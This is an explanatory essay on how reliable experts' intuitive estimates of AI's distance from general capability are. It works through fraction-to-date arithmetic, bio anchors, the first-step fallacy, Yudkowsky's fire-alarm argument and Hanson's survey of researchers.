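# How reliable are intuitive judgments of how close AI systems are to general capability?

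## What is being judged, and how a fraction becomes a date

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the ability of one AI system to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. There is no agreed way to measure how far today's systems fall short of it, so many of the people who build and study them judge the distance mostly from experience. They try a new model, remember what the last one could not do, and form a view of how much is left. Such judgments are intuitive in that they rest on an overall impression rather than an explicit forecasting model or a measured trend.

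Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in an interview published around the start of April 2026 as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that for years he has asked new models to build the same website, one that took him months to build when he was learning to code. During 2025 he needed about four hours and a series of prompts to get the site from a model. In December 2025 a new model produced it from a single prompt. When Kantrowitz suggested that OpenAI had not reached AGI yet, Brockman answered that he was "basically like 70-80% there" and expected to have AGI within a couple of years. He did not calculate the percentage from the website test or anything else, and he conceded that where to draw the line for AGI was currently more a "vibe" than science.

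His 70–80% is a fraction-complete estimate. The same impression can also be expressed as a number of further model generations, meaning major releases in a series such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who thinks that one more improvement like the last would be enough to reach AGI is saying that it is one generation away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a looser unit when he told Forbes that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but no big one, a remark repeated in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. The judgment can also be a date. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports that Altman gave TIME an estimate that the company would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026.

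Each conversion between these forms needs an extra assumption, though people treat the forms as interchangeable. Converting generations into years requires knowing how long a generation lasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, leaving gaps of 29 and 13 months. "Two generations away" could therefore mean nearly five years or a little over two, depending on which gap the speaker has in mind. Converting a fraction into a date is harder.

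### The end points

A judgment of distance also needs an end point, and writers on this subject use several. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across many domains. Brockman's definition covers almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer, and allows the system to stay "jagged", meaning far better than people at some tasks and oddly poor at others.

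High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. The largest of these surveys defines it as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the wording Karnofsky quotes in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*. This is much stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and cost. An older survey used the same term for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. In one place, Sarma and colleagues attach this milder definition to dates that researchers gave when asked about the stricter one, so readers should check which definition an HLMI date is based on.

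Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could come before general capability, because the systems Karnofsky has in mind, which automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress, might transform the world while still failing at many other tasks. It could also come well after, because a new capability may take time to spread. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and its measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will have the same lag, since software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

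People could agree entirely about what GPT-5 can do and still disagree about how far it is from general capability, because they choose different end points. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with language models. He treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. By his definition, the remaining distance has been zero for years. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose scale Sarma and colleagues describe, take a well-educated adult as the standard and divide general intelligence into ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume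 the whole internet to learn. By that standard, a model that gained new skills from more training text may have made little progress.

The date also depends on the end point. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years away, while the median estimate for the full automation of labor was 2116, 93 years away.

### From a fraction to a date

Suppose that a field starts a period of *t* years with some distance to the goal in front of it, and that by the end of the period it has covered a fraction *f* of that distance. Its average speed is *f*/*t* per year. What remains is 1 − *f*. If the speed stays the same, dividing what remains by the speed gives

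years remaining = *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

The table uses *t* = 20 years, the period the economist Robin Hanson used when he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come. It gives the years remaining at constant speed and under two other assumptions about speed.

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 5 years | Speed halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 21 | never |
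| 10% | 180 | 16 | never |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | never |
| 60% | 13 | 3.5 | 32 |

If a field has taken *t* years to cover a fraction *f* of the distance to its goal, then at constant speed the whole distance takes *t*/*f* years. Halving the estimate of *f* doubles that total, which is already long when *f* is small. With *t* = 20, changing *f* from 5% to 10% shortens the forecast by 200 years, while changing it from 50% to 60% shortens it by less than seven. Near a given *f*, a small error changes the answer by about *t*/*f*² times the error, so one percentage point changes it by roughly 80 years when *f* is 5% and by less than one year when *f* is 50%. Probably nobody's impression of a research field is precise enough to tell 5% from 10%, so an expert who offers either number is saying that the goal is far off at the present pace but giving little information about how many years remain.

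Late in development, errors in the estimated wait are smaller in years, but not as a proportion of the true wait. Someone who thinks progress is 90% complete when it is 80% complete will expect to wait 2.2 years instead of 5. For a person making plans, that may be a more serious mistake than a larger error in years made earlier.

The formula also needs a starting point, which people who give fractions usually leave out, as Brockman did. If he was counting from 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, then 70–80% leaves 17 to 30 years at constant speed. Counting from OpenAI's founding, about ten years before he spoke, leaves two and a half to a little over four years. His own "couple of years" fits constant speed only if he was counting from a point between 2018 and 2021, which is roughly when the first GPT models appeared. He probably does not assume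 constant speed, since in the same interview he spoke of AI improving exponentially, partly because OpenAI uses AI to build AI.

Dropping constant speed changes the picture completely. If speed doubles every *d* years, the distance covered after *T* years is proportional to 2^(*T*/*d*) − 1, and the length of the whole journey is the *T* that solves

(2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) / (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1) = *f*.

With a doubling every five years, the 380 years in the first row fall to 21. The gap between the first two rows also shrinks, from two hundred years to five, because halving the fraction now adds only one doubling. Under steady acceleration, an error in *f* therefore changes the date much less, and most of the uncertainty is in the doubling time, which an observer who judges by impression also has to estimate correctly.

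A slowdown makes the date later or means the goal is never reached. If a field's speed halves every 20 years, then in the first 20 years it covers half the distance it will ever cover. A field that has come 5% of the way by then will never get past 10%, and one that has come 50% of the way will approach the goal but never reach it. Only the field in the last row still reaches the goal, after 32 more years instead of 13.

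All of these columns depend on the observer knowing how big the whole is, and in what unit. Brockman said that new releases around December 2025 took AI from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. That is most of the distance if the unit is tasks, but the last fifth could easily take more research than the rest. People in the field also disagree about whether the current approach can reach AGI. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that Brockman sees a "line of sight" to AGI through text models, while Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known researchers in the field, argue that language models alone will not be enough. If LeCun and Hassabis are right, AGI requires ideas that current models do not contain, and trying out those models will not show how much of the remaining distance depends on those ideas. Karnofsky goes further and doubts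 that a trend in how impressive AI systems seem can be a reliable guide at all.

### Consistency and accuracy

We can test whether judgments like these deserve trust by checking their consistency (whether experts agree with each other and with themselves) and their accuracy (whether outcomes match what the experts said).

Anyone can check today whether these judgments are consistent. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) compared Brockman's figure with two other views in the week of his interview. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that AGI was already here. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, rejected the whole framing and called large language models "deeply flawed imitators". Huang's disagreement with Brockman comes mostly from what he meant by AGI. He was thinking of an AI agent that makes a briefly viral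 app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Marcus disagrees about the systems themselves, because he thinks they often fail on problems unlike those they were trained on and that more data will not fix this.

Experts can also differ over the same model. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" at its release in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Taken literally, his first point describes a system at human level. Some of this disagreement is again about definitions, but Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition, work in the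 same organisation and look at the same data.

Karnofsky points to a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave inconsistent forecasts. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061, but the median date for machines that could do AI research was about 2104. These dates can't both be right, because AI research is one of the tasks. Different respondents, chosen at random, answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but random groups from the same population should still give compatible answers.

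If one expert says the field has covered 5% of the distance to general capability and another says 60% of the same distance, at least one of them is badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show whether the error makes general capability seem too near or too far. If both say 60%, they may still both be wrong, since they read the same papers and use the same models.

Checking these judgments for accuracy would show how reliable they are, but we can't yet do that for the end point itself. An estimate that we are some fraction of the way to AGI depends on the total distance, which nobody will know until we get there. Experts therefore have no track record on AGI, as Sarma and colleagues note, however much they know about AI.

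Even the arrival of AGI may not settle whether an earlier estimate of progress was right. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the Astra briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", suggested that future observers might look back at this model as its arrival, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If AGI had arrived, the last 20–30% took five months, though in April he had allowed a couple of years. Without a fixed threshold for AGI, nobody can tell whether progress ran faster than he expected, AGI was already closer in April than he thought, or the threshold moved.

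The evidence on accuracy therefore has to be indirect. Researchers can score judgments about things that get finished or that a test can check at once, such as what a current model can do, how complete an engineering project was when its managers reported on it, and whether a narrower AI milestone came on the predicted date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had aimed for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and according to Latent Space he said in August that Astra met that goal. He was judging his own prediction, but even with an independent judge, a correct prediction of such a milestone would be evidence only about the next stretch of progress. The same forecaster's estimate of the total distance could still be several times too high or too low.

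## Arguments about what successive models can reveal

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of an estimate of how far AI is from general capability, but we can ask whether observing a few successive models gives someone enough information to make one. People have argued about this since the 1960s. Some warn that early successes make the goal look nearer than it is, and others that a breakthrough can look remote to the people who are about to make it.

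### The case for trusting practitioners

Someone who works with a model every day notices things that tests do not record. A coding test marks a program as right or wrong, but a veteran programmer points out in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) that correct code can still be needlessly long, duplicate code from elsewhere in the project, or add complications that somebody has to deal with later. An experienced colleague sees this quickly but may struggle to turn it into a score. This is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down fully.

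Experts in other fields also know many things they have never written down. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, quotes a journalist and an AI researcher who often come across questions that no book or website answers well, although some expert knows the answer and never recorded it. An AI researcher's sense of how much current models lack could be knowledge of this kind. If so, ignoring it because it comes without a formula would mean discarding evidence.

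A series of models also shows a direction, which a single model can't. If each release fixes failures that users ran into with the last one, users learn that the method is still producing improvements, and roughly how fast. A Vox columnist recalls in *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* (Portside, 2024) that experts said deep learning, the technique behind today's models, could never be used for programming. By 2024 programming was one of language models' strongest skills. On that question, people who trusted the direction did better than people who argued from the current model's failures.

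Experience with new models has also moved careful observers' forecasts in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered the odds that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. In 2026, newer models had the opposite effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised a forecast for that year from progress a bit slower than in 2025 to progress a decent amount faster. Measured trends also contributed to these revisions, but if impressions reflected only excitement about the latest release, they would always move towards earlier dates.

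People can sense that AI systems lack something more easily than they can sense how much is missing. The programmer at Second Thoughts is sure that current models lack something but says he doesn't know what. He compares AI with the films he used to watch each year at a computer graphics conference. One year he would marvel at an adventurer in flickering torchlight, and the next year, after seeing a new method for animating hair, he would laugh at how cartoonish the adventurer's hair had been. Such faults become visible only when something better appears, so someone who estimates the remaining distance by counting visible faults will tend to think AGI is nearer than it is.

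### A preschooler, a schoolchild and a high-schooler

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used impressions of successive models to help estimate when AGI would arrive. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. GPT-2 could put together a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 could tell longer stories, correct grammar and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, and it outscored most high-schoolers on their own exams.

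He then estimated the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of each operation. He estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and would grow by about five more in the four years after GPT-4. He also expected large gains from giving models tools, memory and more time to think. He therefore expected another improvement as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler by the end of 2027. That could produce AGI, by which he meant a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" and that his error bars were large.

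Researchers can estimate the growth in compute fairly well, but the school ages used to link compute to capability are impressions. Suppose the labels for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 stand for ages 4, 8 and 16. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, training compute rose by about two orders of magnitude and the "child" gained four years. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compute rose by a similar amount or slightly less, and the child gained eight years. Calling GPT-3 a ten-year-old would make the two steps equal, and nothing about GPT-3 rules that out. Aschenbrenner's remark that AI was developing at about three times the pace of a child (twelve years in four) also depends on these labels.

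The Vox columnist objects that this vertical axis is "completely invented". GPT-3 was much better than schoolchildren at most academic tasks and much worse at learning a new skill from a few examples. Nobody knows where an automated AI researcher belongs on the scale. Aschenbrenner put it about six orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and the columnist asks why not five, seven or ten. The columnist quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agreed that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because "we are too ignorant to rule it out".

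The objection matters less if the automated researcher is in the wrong place on the axis than if it doesn't belong there. At Aschenbrenner's rate of about five orders of magnitude in four years, moving it from five to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4 delays it from 2027 to 2031, if spending on computers can keep rising that fast. Four years is a modest delay for a 100,000-fold error in the amount of compute. But if an AI researcher needs some ability that more compute does not bring, it has no correct place on the scale, and the chart can't be used to predict when it will arrive.

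Kannegieter argued against the high-schooler comparison by listing things that high-schoolers could do and models could not, such as driving. GPT-4's arithmetic fell below 10% accuracy once the numbers had five digits, and on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% while people averaged 84%. Much of this list soon went out of date. Less than five months after his article, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on puzzles of the same kind, using a great deal of computing, and today's models can do long arithmetic by writing and running a short program. A list of what this year's models can't do is a poor guide to how far away AGI is, and tends to make it look too far away.

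His more general point has held up better. He argued that models' strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's that putting both on one scale hides the limits that matter. By December 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, but models still made mistakes about pictures that most people find easy to interpret. Such a system has no single place on the school-age scale, because it would rank with research mathematicians on one task and small children on the other.

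Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027 and could still prove right or wrong. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is much closer to what he predicted than to what his critics expected, but people still direct that research. If he turns out to be right, it will be hard to tell how much the comparisons to school ages helped, since he could have reached the same date from the compute trend with different labels for the models.

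### Karnofsky's argument against an impressiveness trend

Three years before Aschenbrenner's essay, Karnofsky described a similar scale and warned readers not to count on AI following it. He imagined AI passing a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on through PhD-level and eventually Nobel-level science, at regular intervals over several decades. Anyone could then extend the trend to predict when AI would reach the later levels. He wrote that it would be "polite" of AI systems to advance like this, but he saw no reason to expect it.

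His first evidence was that AI had not gained abilities in the order people do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Other orders are possible too. AI might match insects, then mice, then monkeys and finally people, in which case it might not reach the level of a fourth-grader until very near the end. Or it might learn to do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and then in longer periods, which is close to what researchers now measure as a time horizon. Observers who expected AI to advance through the school grades would misjudge its progress in either case.

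Karnofsky then asked what an observer could learn from a single child without knowing how children usually develop. After watching the child from birth to age eight, the observer would not know that it was about a third of the way to being able to start a business or make an original scientific discovery. We know this because we have seen many other people grow up, but we have no other cases to learn from with AI. Even with children, he added, it is hard to tell from an eight-year-old what professional skills the adult will have.

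Karnofsky's last argument is that experts disagree on what counts as impressive. He had often seen one AI researcher call a result huge and another call the same result a minor advance. He borrows a hypothetical chart from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. The chart's vertical axis is "AI impressiveness", and transformative AI arrives where the rising trend crosses a marked level. Karnofsky thinks experts would fiercely dispute any definition of that axis.

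He quotes a passage from Cotra's report that describes two widely different readings of the same AI systems. Some experts with short timelines said that AI could essentially see as well as people, understand written information and win at almost every strategy game, so training larger models on more kinds of problems might produce transformative AI in a decade or two. Others said that AI needed far more data than people, could not apply what it had learned to slightly different situations and showed little structured reasoning, so several major breakthroughs were still needed. Both descriptions of the systems were largely true.

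Some experts may still be able to read the trend well, but others have trouble identifying those experts in advance. AI progress since 2021 has also followed the exam ladder more closely than Karnofsky expected. GPT-4 did well on school exams in 2023, by 2025 the best models could solve PhD-level problems in mathematics and science, and by late 2026 AI was producing original mathematics. But AI climbed the ladder in a few years instead of the decades he had imagined, so the ladder gave much less warning. It was also a poor measure of other abilities. GPT-5 could solve those PhD-level problems, but Second Thoughts notes that the model often misjudged which questions needed careful thought.

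### Tracking an underlying quantity

Karnofsky proposed tracking something measurable that drives progress. Water does not bubble as it heats from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, so an observer looking for bubbles sees no progress, but one with a thermometer can predict when it will boil. In January 2020, few places seemed headed for full hospitals and closed schools, but some people predicted both from the growth in Covid cases.

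The water example works because we know that water boils at 212 degrees. We don't know the equivalent threshold for AI, but Cotra tried to estimate it in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Her method, known as biological anchors, uses biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. One anchor is based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and a much larger one on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and then estimated when somebody could afford that much training.

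In simplified form, if the required amount of effective compute is *R* times today's and the available amount grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

years remaining = log *R* / log *g*.

Scott Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), his review of how the forecast fared. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, and later data from the research group Epoch AI put it at 10.7 times. The table applies the formula to both rates, and to gaps a hundred times smaller and larger than Alexander's figure. Cotra's dates were later because her own model was more complicated, with growth slowing over time.

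| Gap in 2020 | Arrival if growth is 3.6× a year | Arrival if growth is 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 2038 | 2030 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 2042 | 2032 |
| 14 orders of magnitude | 2045 | 2034 |

Misjudging the threshold for general capability by a factor of a hundred changes the forecast date by two to four years, while misjudging the growth rate changes it by about ten. Cotra's forecast went wrong in roughly the second way. Alexander finds that she was right to expect computing power to drive progress and fairly accurate about spending and the price of chips. But her central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year and it turned out to be about 200%.

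Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was partly a judgment call. She started from a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for something nobody has built. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one. The approach Karnofsky recommended therefore still contained an intuitive judgment, but other people could find it, see how much depended on it and correct it. When one reviewer put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

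In Karnofsky (2021), *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used the method to argue that a probability under 10% or over 50% for transformative AI by 2036 would be hard for him to defend. He never claimed that the method could give an exact year. Although 2036 is still ten years away, a range that wide already allowed for much faster progress than Cotra's central estimate did.

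### Progress that leads nowhere

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought the mistake was more basic than the choice of axis. It was to believe that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as a step towards it. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, when climbing could take it a few metres closer but never all the way.

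Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in one area, they often assume the field is that much closer to general AI. Her three examples of systems that people described as first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-winning Watson and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle that none of them overcame was common sense.

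Mitchell adds that intuition goes wrong here partly because we are mostly unaware of the work our brains do when we recognise a face or walk down a crowded street. We therefore underrate how hard these tasks are for a machine, and we overrate how hard chess is for one because it is hard for us. As a result, a machine that plays chess brilliantly looks much closer to general intelligence than it is.

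*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a related selection effect. Researchers can only guess how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that AI manages first will tend to be the ones for which they overestimated it. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, people learned something about the progress of AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought.

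The record since 2021 gives Mitchell's argument mixed support. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside chess, and Watson did not start the new era that IBM advertised. But OpenAI and its competitors scaled up and extended GPT-3's approach until it produced systems that hold long conversations, write large programs and prove theorems. Mitchell had listed conversation as effortless for people and among the hardest things for machines. General capability may still need something that none of GPT-3's successors have, but the approach has gone much further than Mitchell's argument would lead one to expect.

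People greeted all three systems with the same phrase, so an observer could not have told from their excitement which one mattered. Knowing how the systems worked would have helped. In 2017, Yudkowsky distinguished Deep Blue, which relied on techniques specific to chess, from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which applied fairly general learning methods to one game. This distinction depends on expert knowledge of the methods rather than on how impressive the results look, and that knowledge is a good reason to listen to experts.

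### Breakthroughs that feel remote

Yudkowsky's essay mainly warns against the opposite error. He wrote it for people who planned to start work on AI safety once AGI was visibly near, and he argued that no such moment would come. In 1901, he says, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. He does not claim that advances predicted to take fifty years usually take two.

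The Wright story is Wright's own memory of a low point, told in a speech in France in 1908, after he had succeeded. The Fermi story is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible at all and gave no date, and things given a ten per cent chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits that he didn't keep the citation.

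He chose both examples because the inventors were surprised, but it is just as easy to find examples of people who expected success too soon. Mitchell recalls that in 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The inventors' stories show that makers can badly overestimate the remaining distance, but not how often they do.

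A reader commenting on the essay explains why even a perfect forecaster could be in Wright's position. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is twenty at the start and still twenty just before the winning roll. Similarly, if AGI needs one more insight and the chance of finding it is 2% every year, a well-informed observer will say "fifty years" every year until somebody finds it.

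If AGI instead needs *k* insights, one after another, each with a small yearly chance *p*, then the expected wait is *k*/*p* and its standard deviation is about √*k*/*p*. The ratio of the standard deviation to the expected wait is therefore about 1/√*k*, which is 1 when one insight is missing and a fifth when 25 are. Watching successive models is most useful when the remaining work consists of many small steps, because each step visibly shortens the wait. But the observer has to know roughly how many steps are left, and Altman, who expects "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", disagrees with sceptics such as LeCun about that number.

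Yudkowsky gives further reasons why experts may place AGI too far away. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but most experts judge from their own knowledge. They also judge difficulty by their current tools. People he asked on Twitter thought one computer science graduate could do in a week whatever the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Companies pay engineers to work on whatever is still hard, so the work will feel hard to them at every stage.

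Yudkowsky also describes a panel at which several famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models did not reach about 90% until 2019, so the second prediction seems to have narrowly held. Yudkowsky was struck by how tentative the researchers became when he asked for something specific and soon, after being so confident about the distant future.

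The two warnings can both be right. When we learn something new, the odds of one hypothesis against another change by the ratio of how likely the new information was under each of them. For an impression *E*, that ratio is

P(*E* | AGI is near) / P(*E* | AGI is far).

The first-step fallacy is to treat amazement as strong evidence that AGI is near, although people were also amazed when AGI was decades away. Yudkowsky argues that a sense of difficulty is weak evidence too, because researchers would have it even if AGI were near. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of researchers would find the problem baffling if AGI were thirty years away, and 70% if it were three years away. Learning that a researcher is baffled then raises the odds of thirty years over three by a factor of less than 1.3. Neither argument shows whether today's impressions make AGI seem nearer or further away than it is.

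By late 2026, part of Yudkowsky's forecast had come true. He predicted that the signs would stay open to dispute, and people still argue about whether models like Astra amount to AGI, are close to it or lack something basic. He was wrong to expect that people could never call AGI imminent before the end without fear of looking foolish, as OpenAI's president now does so at product launches. Alexander said the dates in the current discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later ones mostly limited to people who think the present approach will fail.

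### When intuition can become skilled

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question, agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert must work in an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and must have had long practice with good feedback. Experienced fire commanders and intensive care nurses can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can be skilled at one part of their job and not at another, and that they can't tell which parts they are skilled at from how confident they feel.

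AI progress has some of the regularity that reliable intuition requires. More effective compute has produced better models for more than a decade, so a researcher can learn from experience what another tenfold increase tends to do. But nobody has observed how these improvements relate to the distance from general capability. The cues people use to judge models also change. Fluent writing was a reasonable sign of understanding when only people could write fluently, but language models weakened that link.

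Short-range and long-range judgments differ even more in the feedback they get. Someone who thinks that the next model will fix a certain fault finds out within months, but someone who thinks that we are 60% of the way to AGI finds out only at the end, if at all. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, a practitioner could become good at predicting the next release and have no skill at judging how far away AGI is, yet feel equally sure about both.

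Even frequent feedback may not be enough when the pace of progress is changing. Cotra, who now works at the evaluation organisation METR and is one of the most experienced forecasters in the field, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14 of that year. By March 5, her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). As the "again" in her title indicates, she had made the same kind of mistake before.

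An exchange under Karnofsky's 2021 post shows how hard it is for people to check their own judgment over longer periods. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI could bring the world to a point of no return by 2036 by any of several routes. Karnofsky replied that there had been several possible routes in 1970 and 1990 too, and asked what was different now. He added his own impression that, although GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, nobody seemed to have got it to do anything much like a person doing a useful job. A year later ChatGPT appeared, and within five years AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. In his answer at the time, Kokotajlo said that several routes now looked plausible, where fifteen years earlier there had been only the chance of an unprecedented breakthrough. But he conceded that he might have been just as excited in 2006 if he had been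 thinking about AI then, and that finding out would require wiping his memory and sending him back.

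## Surveys that ask experts how far along AI is

Kokotajlo can't check what he would have thought in 2006, but surveys record what experts thought before they knew what came next. Most surveys of AI researchers ask when AI will reach human-level ability. Robin Hanson instead asked researchers how much of the distance to that level their own subfields had covered. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later included a version of his question in its large surveys.

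### Hanson's respondents

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he compared the field he knew then with what he saw in 2012, when he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true, which he thought was a good result for such a hard problem.

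A few other people at the conference who had worked in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Over the next five years, Hanson asked researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, about fifteen in all. He wanted them to judge their subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can redefine a subfield to fit whatever went well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The table gives ten of them, with the year in which each subfield would reach human level if it kept progressing at the same average rate.

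| Researcher | Subfield | Asked in | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | already past human level | before 1993 |
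| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | 2195 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5990 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports a median wait of 372 years from 2020. For each answer, AI Impacts divided twenty years by the fraction of the way to human-level AI covered in that time, then subtracted the twenty years and the years between the answer and 2020. Mitchell's answer of 5% gives the median, since 20/0.05 is 400, and subtracting 20 and 8 leaves 372. Hanson himself gave a looser estimate of at least a century at current rates of progress, and maybe a great many centuries. He later added that a broadly capable AI would probably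 take longer than the typical subfield, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields.

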